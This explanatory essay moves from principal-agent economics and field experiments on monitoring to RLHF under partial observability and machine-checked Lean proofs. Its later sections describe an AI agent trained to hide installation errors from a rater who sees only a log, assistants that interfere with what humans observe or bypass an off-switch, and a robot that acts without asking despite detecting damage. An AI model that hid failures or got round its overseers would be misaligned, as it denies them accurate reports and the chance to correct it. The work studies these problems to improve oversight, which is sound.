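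The courier can't influence the weather, and his employer can't judge his effort from the weather alone. Knowing the weather still helps, because a late parcel is much stronger evidence of slacking on a clear day than in a storm. Now suppose half the customers who receive a late parcel complain, however hard the courier worked. The ratio is then 2 with or without a complaint, so complaints add no information about his effort if the employer already knows which parcels were late.

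Holmström's condition is easier to meet than the condition for reducing errors in verdicts. Learning which customers had bought before did not reduce the shop overseer's errors, because it never changed the best verdict. Pay can vary by a few dollars, so an employer can use evidence too weak to reverse a yes-or-no decision. The theorem assumes the evidence is free, but in practice it must also be worth its cost.

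In this model, the employer has to fine the courier even when she is confident that he worked hard. She has set the fine so that he will work hard, and she knows that he does, so when he is late on a clear day, she can be confident that he was unlucky. An overseer who wanted only to judge each delivery correctly would let him off, but the employer has to fine him, because otherwise he would have no reason to keep working hard.

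### What happens to the unmeasured part of a job

Holmström's courier decides only how hard to work. Most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Wilson observed that in government agencies, work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains why.

In a simple version of their model, a worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another. The employer's measures are good enough to reward these hours at rates b₁ and b₂, and the effort costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. The worker chooses the hours that maximize

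b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, so the worker puts every hour into the task with the higher rate. He does both only if the rates are equal. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, b₂ is zero, and the worker spends no time on it if there is any positive reward for the first.

Suppose an elevator technician does repairs, which the firm can count, and preventive maintenance, which it can't. On a fixed wage, he works eight hours a day and divides them equally, as the firm asks. If the value to the firm is repair hours multiplied by maintenance hours, it gets 4 × 4 = 16. The firm then introduces a bonus for repairs, so he works ten hours, all on repairs, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. The firm measured the repairs accurately and he responded strongly to the bonus, but the firm would have done better to pay no bonus.

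This is consistent with Holmström's earlier result that any informative signal is worth using, because the repair count is evidence of how hard the technician works only if he can't raise it by skipping maintenance. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. An employer can also separate the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the others to somebody on a fixed wage. The survey *Incentives in Organizations* describes a group of such models as ones in which firms get what they pay for.

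The example is extreme because every hour a technician spends on repairs is taken from maintenance. If a technician who is already repairing an elevator can oil it with almost no extra effort, a bonus for repairs might even increase maintenance. An employer can't tell from the theory alone which case applies.

### Digging into village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Village officials could report more sand, gravel and labor than they had used and keep the difference. A new road with too little gravel can look much like a good one. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. A randomly chosen group learned in advance that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

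Olken measured theft separately from these audits. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material was in them, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built short test roads without any theft to find out how much material is normally lost during construction and measurement. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported spending.

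About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19% in villages that expected an audit. Olken estimates the effect at about 8 percentage points. Even a certain audit left most of the theft in place, partly because the auditors mostly found faulty paperwork and procedures, which seldom prove that anyone stole. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Holmström and Milgrom would predict this kind of shift from a benefit that auditors look for to one that they are less likely to punish.

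Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations had little effect on average, reducing missing wages but not missing materials. Workers know whether they were paid and have a personal reason to complain if they weren't. When the gravel is too thin, each villager loses only a little and can hardly judge its depth from the surface.

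### Cameras in Indian schools

In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied 113 small, single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan. In 57 of them, the teacher received a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 for every day that counted beyond the tenth. Teachers in the other 56 schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

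The researchers checked attendance through unannounced visits. Teachers were absent 42% of the time in the comparison schools and 21% in the schools with cameras. After a year, children in the camera schools scored a modest 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Teachers received the cameras and the new pay together, so comparing the schools can't separate their effects. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the pay.

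The photographs proved that a teacher was at school, but she could have posed for two pictures and done nothing in between. During the unannounced visits, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching, when present, as teachers without them. This differs from the elevator example, where paying for the measured part of the job ruined the rest. The researchers' explanation is that the main burden of the job was giving up whatever else the teacher could have done that day, and that teaching took little extra effort once she was at school.

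Attendance was therefore a good thing to pay for, even though it didn't measure the children's learning, which was the purpose of the job. This conclusion depends on the researchers' visits and tests, since the photographs would have looked the same if the children had learned nothing. An employer who rewards a partial measure needs occasional checks like these on what it misses.

### Fewer checks on purchasing officers in Pakistan

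In Punjab, Pakistan, officers who bought supplies for government offices needed a separate accounting office to approve their spending. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. One group received more authority, including cash for small purchases without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good performance, a third had both the authority and the bonuses, and a comparison group had neither.

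The researchers collected detailed descriptions of generic goods such as paper and pens to compare what different officers paid for the same quality. Giving officers more authority without bonuses reduced prices by 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average.

These effects depended on the monitors. Authority helped more where the accounting office tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, and bonuses worked where it did not. This is plausible because an officer waiting for an approval can't do much about prices, whatever the bonus. Some monitors in Punjab caused losses themselves, and officers bought more cheaply when the monitors had less power over them. Most of the theory above doesn't cover this, because it assumes that overseers want correct verdicts and lack only the facts.

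Some officers may have used their new freedom to steal, but on these goods any such losses were smaller than the savings. The method requires goods that are easy to compare. If an office orders custom-built laboratory equipment, no list of attributes will show whether the price was fair, and a careful review before payment might be worth the delay.

Olken found that more checking reduced losses, while Bandiera and colleagues found that less checking did. The Indonesian auditors also inspected the roads, so better information might explain part of the difference. But much of what they found concerned paperwork, which was also the main concern of the accounting office in Punjab. The timing of the checks is probably at least as important. Indonesian villages could build their roads without waiting for the auditors, but officers in Punjab couldn't complete a purchase until the accounting office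 had approved it.

### What depends on the worker being human

Some of these conclusions would hold for any worker, including an AI agent. If the steps determine the quality of a tin can, it makes no difference who or what carries them out. An AI agent that handles deliveries may also be late because of a storm, so an overseer judging its performance should check the weather. Other conclusions depend on things that people care about and an AI agent may not.

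In Holmström's model, the employer wants better signals because workers dislike risk. A worker who didn't mind risk and could cover any loss would work just as hard if his pay depended only on the result, so the extra signals would save the employer nothing. That reason may not apply to an AI agent, but the signals would still help anyone who has to judge a particular action.

The case for a fixed wage depends even more on human motives, because it assumes that the technician will do a reasonable day's work, and divide it as the firm asks, without a reward for either. Economists have become more willing to make this kind of assumption. *Solving Agency Problems*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2014 *World Development Report*, reviews models in which people enjoy a task for its own sake, care about others, follow social norms or try to live up to an identity. The purchasing officers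 in Punjab presumably had some such motive, or at least cared about their careers, since those given more authority but no bonus still found lower prices.

An AI agent trained only to raise a measured score would have no such motive, so taking away the reward for repairs wouldn't bring the maintenance back. A language model may have learned something similar to professional norms from human writing and later training, but an employer would need evidence of that before relying on it for work that nobody can measure.

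Overseers can also rely on people's concern for their careers and reputations. An employee who expects to need a reference in five years has a reason to avoid misconduct that might only come to light by then. An Indonesian village official has to go on living among the people who heard the auditors' findings. *Incentives in Organizations* also covers models of repeated dealings, in which firms can base rewards on subjective assessments of performance. An overseer has much less leverage over an AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one and has no stake in the next. The company that sells the agent has a reputation to protect, but it may know no more than the customer about what the agent did on a particular day.

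Clan control seems the hardest to apply to AI. Ouchi thought it needed stable membership, because people acquire values slowly, and he warned that a clan can go far wrong before anyone corrects it. Hospitals can put some trust in a medical degree because they have seen how generations of doctors behave. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer may replace it within months. Copies of one model are more alike than any group of doctors, so overseers can learn about some copies from experience with others. But if training gave the model a fault that overseers can't see, every copy is likely to have it.

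## Training an AI on ratings by people who see only a log

AI developers use rewards during training to influence what an AI does, and these rewards often depend on ratings by people who see only part of what it did. A wrong rating does lasting damage because training makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever was rated well.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each attempt a score, and developers then train the AI to get high scores. If raters saw everything, enough choices would reveal how much they valued each attempt, apart from a constant added to every score. The constant doesn't change which behavior is best.

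Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the rater sees only a log.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software for running computations on the card. The agent sees the whole system. It can add an instruction to the CUDA installation command to discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

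The paper gives each attempt a total value, which researchers call its return.

| What happened | True return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed the drivers and stopped | 1 | Drivers installed |
| It then installed CUDA | 11 | Drivers installed, CUDA installed |
| CUDA failed and the error was shown | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA failed and the error was hidden | −4 − r | Drivers installed |

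Here r is how much the rater dislikes the hiding itself. The rater can't tell stopping after the drivers from hiding a failure, although their returns differ by at least 5.

A rater who sees only "drivers installed" has to guess what happened. Let h be her suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The return she believes in is the average of the two true returns, weighted by her beliefs:

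believed return = (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A failure that the agent shows gets −4. Hiding it therefore pays whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the value in most of the paper's experiments, hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only when the rater is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a bare log conceals a failure. The threshold would be 50% if r were 5 and 100% if r were 0. It is high because an agent that shows a failure always loses five points, while a rater who sees a bare log may believe that nothing failed. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of r and h, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

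Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 50%.

| Behavior | True average return | Believed average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, although the rater would prefer to see them and has never rewarded hiding on purpose.

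This result depends on the rater's suspicion staying the same. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, every bare log hides a failure. A rater who realized this would raise her suspicion to 100%, and the agent would again do better by showing errors. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves could give correct feedback on average without seeing any log, but they call this case unrealistic. Raters would have to keep up with the agent's behavior as it changes throughout training, and they can't detect those changes from the bare logs.

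### Too much suspicion

Telling raters to be more suspicious can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which returns 1, because trying CUDA openly returns −2.5 on average. But a rater with a suspicion of 90% values a bare log at −4.4, which is worse than −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

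Less suspicion doesn't help either, because when suspicion is below 5/6, the agent tries CUDA and hides the errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF produce the right behavior. Trying CUDA and hiding the errors leaves, at worst, the same bare log as stopping, and sometimes the agent gets credit for a success.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing believed and true returns. If the believed return of an attempt is higher, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaging these errors over everything an agent does allows a comparison between its behavior and the truly best behavior:

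- **Deceptive inflation** means that the average overestimation error is higher and the believed return is higher too.
- **Overjustification** means that the average underestimation error is lower but the true return is also lower.

Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, a term whose definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Attempting a hopeless installation to reassure the rater is overjustification. The paper compares this to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser how much work he did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

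The paper proves that if RLHF leads to the wrong behavior, at least one of these failures must appear. More exactly, suppose the trained behavior has the highest possible believed return but not the highest true return, and the truly best behavior doesn't have the highest believed return. Then, compared with the truly best behavior, the trained behavior shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines the log, that comparisons are unlimited, that training finds the optimum, and that raters choose by believed return, with errors that become rarer as the difference in believed return grows.

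The theorem holds because believed return minus true return equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. This difference is larger for the trained behavior than for the best behavior, because the trained behavior has a higher believed return and a lower true return. The trained behavior must therefore have more overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation error, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't show how much true return is lost, and the loss could be tiny.

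Real raters have made mistakes of this kind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

### What ratings can reveal about the true return

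Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats the rater as if she saw everything. If the developers knew exactly what she believes when she sees each log, they could try to work backward from her ratings to the true return. Lang and colleagues prove when this is possible.

The true return can be written as a list of numbers, one for each possible history of events. The belief matrix B has a row for each log and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives to that history when she sees that log. The believed return for a log is the average of the true returns, weighted by the probabilities in that log's row.

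If some numbers in the list of returns change but the increases and decreases cancel out in every row's average, the rater's choices stay the same. The kernel of B is the set of all such changes. Not every change is possible, though, because a history's return is the sum of the rewards for the situations the agent passes through, and many histories share the same situations. For example, raising the reward for installing the drivers raises the return of every history that includes it. The possible changes make up the image of Γ, which is Lang and colleagues' symbol for the map from rewards to returns.

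The theorem is that ratings fix the true return, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

The ratings determine the true return only if no change to it is both invisible to the rater and possible to produce with rewards. If such a change exists, adding it to the true return gives a different return that fits the ratings equally well, and the developers can't tell which is right, however many comparisons they collect. Control engineers use a test of the same form to check whether sensors determine a chosen quantity.

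In another example from the paper, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one, so a log with only "Python installed" could mean that NumPy was installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves success, but the rater then loses r points because she doesn't want to read it.

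An agent trained with standard RLHF never chooses the default setting here, although it is the best one. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the agent skips NumPy if the rater is more than 30% confident that a bare log means success. If she is less confident than that, it produces the detailed log that she doesn't want.

Her ratings nevertheless contain enough information to find the true return. All the other logs have only one explanation each, so the developers can read the returns of those histories directly from the ratings. All histories have the same length, with idle steps filling any remaining time, so the rewards add up as follows:

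return(Python, then stop) = return(Python, then NumPy fails) − return(NumPy fails without Python) + return(do nothing).

The two failures cancel out, leaving Python and the idle steps, which gives the return of stopping after Python. The return of a quiet success can then be worked out from the rater's value for the bare log. For example, suppose stopping is worth 1 and the rater thinks the bare log is equally likely to come from stopping or from a quiet success. If she values that log at 3.5, a quiet success must be worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

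The CUDA example fails the test. A log that reports a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be discarded. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, then adding 100 to the reward for a success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from the reward for an ordinary success leaves her average for this log at 11. Neither kind of success could produce any other log, so none of her ratings change. But an agent trained on the altered rewards would always discard errors, because a success would then be worth 111 with errors discarded and −89 otherwise.

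In the CUDA case, even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can't rule out a return that rewards hiding. A log that recorded the agent's commands as well as their output could rule it out, because the rater could then tell the two kinds of success apart and tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop.

### A small test of belief-aware training

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on both examples with a simulated rater. They compared standard RLHF with a version whose reward model used the rater's exact beliefs, and they set r to 1 throughout.

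| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a bare log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try CUDA, show errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed log | Default log | Default log |

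Standard RLHF was wrong in all four cases, and the belief-aware version was right in three. The theorem explains both NumPy successes, so developers could have counted on those in advance, and it allows for the CUDA failure. It doesn't explain the CUDA success, which the paper attributes to luck, because the ratings there still fit some harmful returns. All ten training runs made the same choice, so the training procedure presumably happened to settle on a harmless return, and a different procedure might not.

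Even those two relied on knowing the rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. When the ratings don't determine the return, modeling beliefs can make behavior worse. In one of the paper's examples, some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does.

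### Describing beliefs by features

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole, because nobody can list her probability for every possible history of a real computer. Her rating is the sum of the values she puts on the features, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

In one of their examples, a rater judges several pieces of code and misses the only security hole among them. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she dislikes security holes, and a return that rewards them fits just as well. (She can read all the code, so she lacks skill rather than information, but the mathematics is the same.)

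Having her also rate a piece of code with a hole she notices solves the problem. Suppose she rates the first piece 3, believing it valid, and rates otherwise identical code with a visible hole −5. A hole therefore lowers her rating by 8. Developers who know that the first piece also has a hole can correct its score from 3 to −5, even though she never found it. In general, she has to believe that each important feature is present in at least some of what she rates, and in enough different combinations for developers to separate its value from the values of the others.

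This requires something that can find the holes she misses. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the list of features. These don't have to match the rater's own concepts, as long as weighted sums can translate them into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened.

For pure information gaps, Lang and Forré propose a small change to RLHF. The reward model is given only what the rater saw while it learns from the ratings, but is given the full record when it later scores the agent. In the CUDA example, it could learn from openly logged failures that failures are bad, then penalize a hidden failure in the full record. Lang and Forré haven't tested this. It would work only if the model recognizes a failure in the full record as the same thing as a failure in the logs. The model also couldn't learn how much the rater dislikes hiding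 in itself, because no log shows the hiding.

### Assistants that share the human's goals

The CUDA agent hides errors because its training rewards it for appearing to do well. Correcting the reward wouldn't remove every reason to hide information or bypass an overseer. The Berkeley dissertation *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* connects the RLHF failures with results about assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI assistant and a human want the same outcome but only the human knows exactly what it is.

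Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether such an assistant would ever interfere with what the human sees. They count an action as interference if another available action would have had the same effects and given her more information. They prove that the best possible assistant sometimes has to interfere, even when the human also acts perfectly.

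Suppose a human is choosing between two versions of a program by reading their release notes. The assistant has discovered that one version crashes. It can't send her a message, but it can blank out either set of notes. If she knows that it blanks out the notes of versions that crash, she loses some details but learns which version crashes, which is more important. The assistant's policy as a whole gives her more information than leaving all the notes alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution always exists in which the policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the human observes, even if individual actions do.

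They also find that an assistant may hide information to learn what the human wants from the choices she then makes. It has no such reason if she can tell it her preferences. It may also hide information to simplify a choice that she would get wrong more often if she had all the facts. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. She may be less certain, but she isn't systematically misled. The CUDA rater, however, is misled because her beliefs don't match what the agent does.

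An assistant that shares the human's goals may also have a reason to act without permission. Earlier work on the "off-switch game" found that an AI serving a fully informed, rational human never benefits from stopping her from switching it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AI can benefit from doing so when each side knows something the other doesn't.

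In their example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

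If the AI always asks, the human knows only her version. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she allows it only on version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. She can then infer from a question that the code is newer, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, even though the AI sometimes runs older code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known the code was older.

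If the AI could tell her the type of code, she could make every decision herself, and the average would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always leave the decision to the human if it can pass on everything it sees. Giving the human some of the missing information never lowers the best achievable average, but it can make the best AI defer to her less often. Letting the AI send her only a limited message can have the same effect. A designer who isn't sure that the AI shares the human's goals might reasonably require it to ask every time and accept an average of 1.

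These calculations assume that the human understands what a question from the AI means. Tong gives an example in which she doesn't. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator values this at 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve if asked. The robot's sensors have found a broken bracket, but asking her carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall.

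Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. A question then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of damage from 30% to 100%, and she stops the robot. She doesn't need to see the sensor data or know what a shelf bracket is. Without this understanding, she would stop the robot only if she already put the chance of damage above about 34%. She could also learn from accidents, since 90% of attempts on a damaged shelf topple the stack or drop the item, but only after the harm has happened.

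Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare and therefore informative. The design depends on the robot sharing the operator's goals. A robot trained like the CUDA agent, on ratings from someone who sees only a log, might learn not to ask, because a question would draw attention to a problem that the log doesn't show.

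## Mathematical proofs checked by a program

A mathematician reading a proof has everything that determines whether it is valid on the page, unlike the warehouse operator, who has to worry about whether her robot would tell her of a broken bracket. The author's failed attempts, sources and honesty make no difference to the proof's validity. But experts may need months to check a long proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that mathematics has a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally verify every result. Proof assistants, such as the programming language Lean, use a computer to check proofs.

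### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem and proof in Lean. The theorem is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true.

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. A and B stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is a name for the assumption that A ∧ B holds. The second line is the proof. It takes the right half of h, which proves B, and the left half, which proves A, and pairs them in that order.

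Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. Under one rule, a pair proves B ∧ A if its first part proves B and its second part proves A. Under another, h.right proves B if h proves A ∧ B. The proof above follows these rules, so the kernel accepts it. If the two halves were in the opposite order, the first would prove A where the rule requires a proof of B, and the kernel would reject the file. Much longer proofs also consist of small steps that the kernel can test.

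The kernel can check a proof without information about how it was found. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem directly, through a series of instructions, and with a single command that searches for a proof automatically. The kernel applies the same rules to the result each time, and it would apply them to a proof from an AI that had failed ten thousand times first. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that, in theory, once the statement is correct, only the proof's existence matters, not its contents. In practice, a complicated proof can use up a computer's memory, and a badly organized one is hard to update.

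### What an overseer still has to trust

A Lean proof is a certificate only if the kernel has no serious bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan showed that the same bug allowed a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

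The file had also passed nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote independently, because a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design. A second checker therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. The AI model Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that this kernel can't accept a proof of a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so the supervisor used AI to translate the kernel into the programming language Rust. An overseer can run both versions, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

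An author can also assume part of what needs proving. In Lean, the author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare new axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said an extra axiom might be reasonable for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thought each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

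The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. The overseer writes the statement in a file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the axioms she permits. The AI supplies a second file with the same statement and a real proof, and Comparator checks it against the first. Without this check, the AI's file could make Lean interpret the statement differently from how the overseer reads it. She should also run the check in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles.

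### The machine-checked results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code but the three withdrawn ones did not.

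Any attempt to write that argument in Lean would have failed at the step with the wrong sign. But the withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three resulted from one mistake, and even if every manuscript were equally likely to contain it, it would have had a 55% chance of occurring in one without code.

A manuscript can also have Lean code without a checked proof of its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. An overseer who checked only that the code compiled would wrongly count the conjecture as machine-checked.

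The same month, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. A formal refutation has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as one step. If the definition let an algorithm solve a whole formula in one step, the refutation would be trivial. Fortnow also reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is good evidence that the result holds under the ordinary definitions.

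Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little an overseer may need to read. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had written a Lean proof, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. The final statement, reproduced in Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), takes four lines. The proof's own checks confirm that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, using only the standard axioms.

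The code Anthropic gave Buzzard contained all the information he needed for a verdict, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Asher found that the intermediate theorems often differ from those in the published papers. Some are narrower, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated showed an error. The differences don't affect the verdict on Fermat's theorem, but they would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use an intermediate theorem for something else.

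### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed. Nobody can prove it, but somebody could prove its negation and announce a machine-checked disproof of the theorem.

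Suppose an author notices the problem and tries to require positive numbers, but writes the inequalities the wrong way round:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : x < 0) (hy : y < 0)
    (hz : z < 0) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n :=
  (Nat.not_lt_zero x hx).elim
```

The last line is a complete proof. It uses the fact that no natural number is less than zero, which contradicts the assumption hx, and anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is true, but only because it applies to no numbers. The kernel rejects a proof with a reversed sign, but if the sign is reversed in the statement, the proof can become trivial. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that an error of this kind produces no visible failure.

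Auditors look for such errors by reading the statement and trying simple cases. Setting every number to zero exposes the first mistake. An auditor can find the second by asking for one example that meets all the conditions. The correct version has one, such as x = y = z = 1 and n = 3, but the reversed version has none.

Audits take much longer when a statement depends on new definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an important problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The relevant definitions are about 5,600 lines long, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

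Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. But if a definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

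Descriptions of even simpler results are often inaccurate. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Asher had one AI agent compare parts of the Fermat proof with the published papers and a second agent challenge its report. This saves a person a great deal of reading, but that person must then rely on the agents' judgment that two statements mean the same thing, and no kernel can check that judgment.

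The kernel also can't judge whether a result matters. It accepts `swap` just as it accepts Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician has to judge that, as Buzzard did when he recognized that Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript on Lech's conjecture is impressive even without the main result. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but worry that a rush to formalize everything would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

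### Random checks and their error rates

Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. Langley cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. AI is reducing the work required, but for some tasks an overseer can get nearly the same assurance from a much simpler check.

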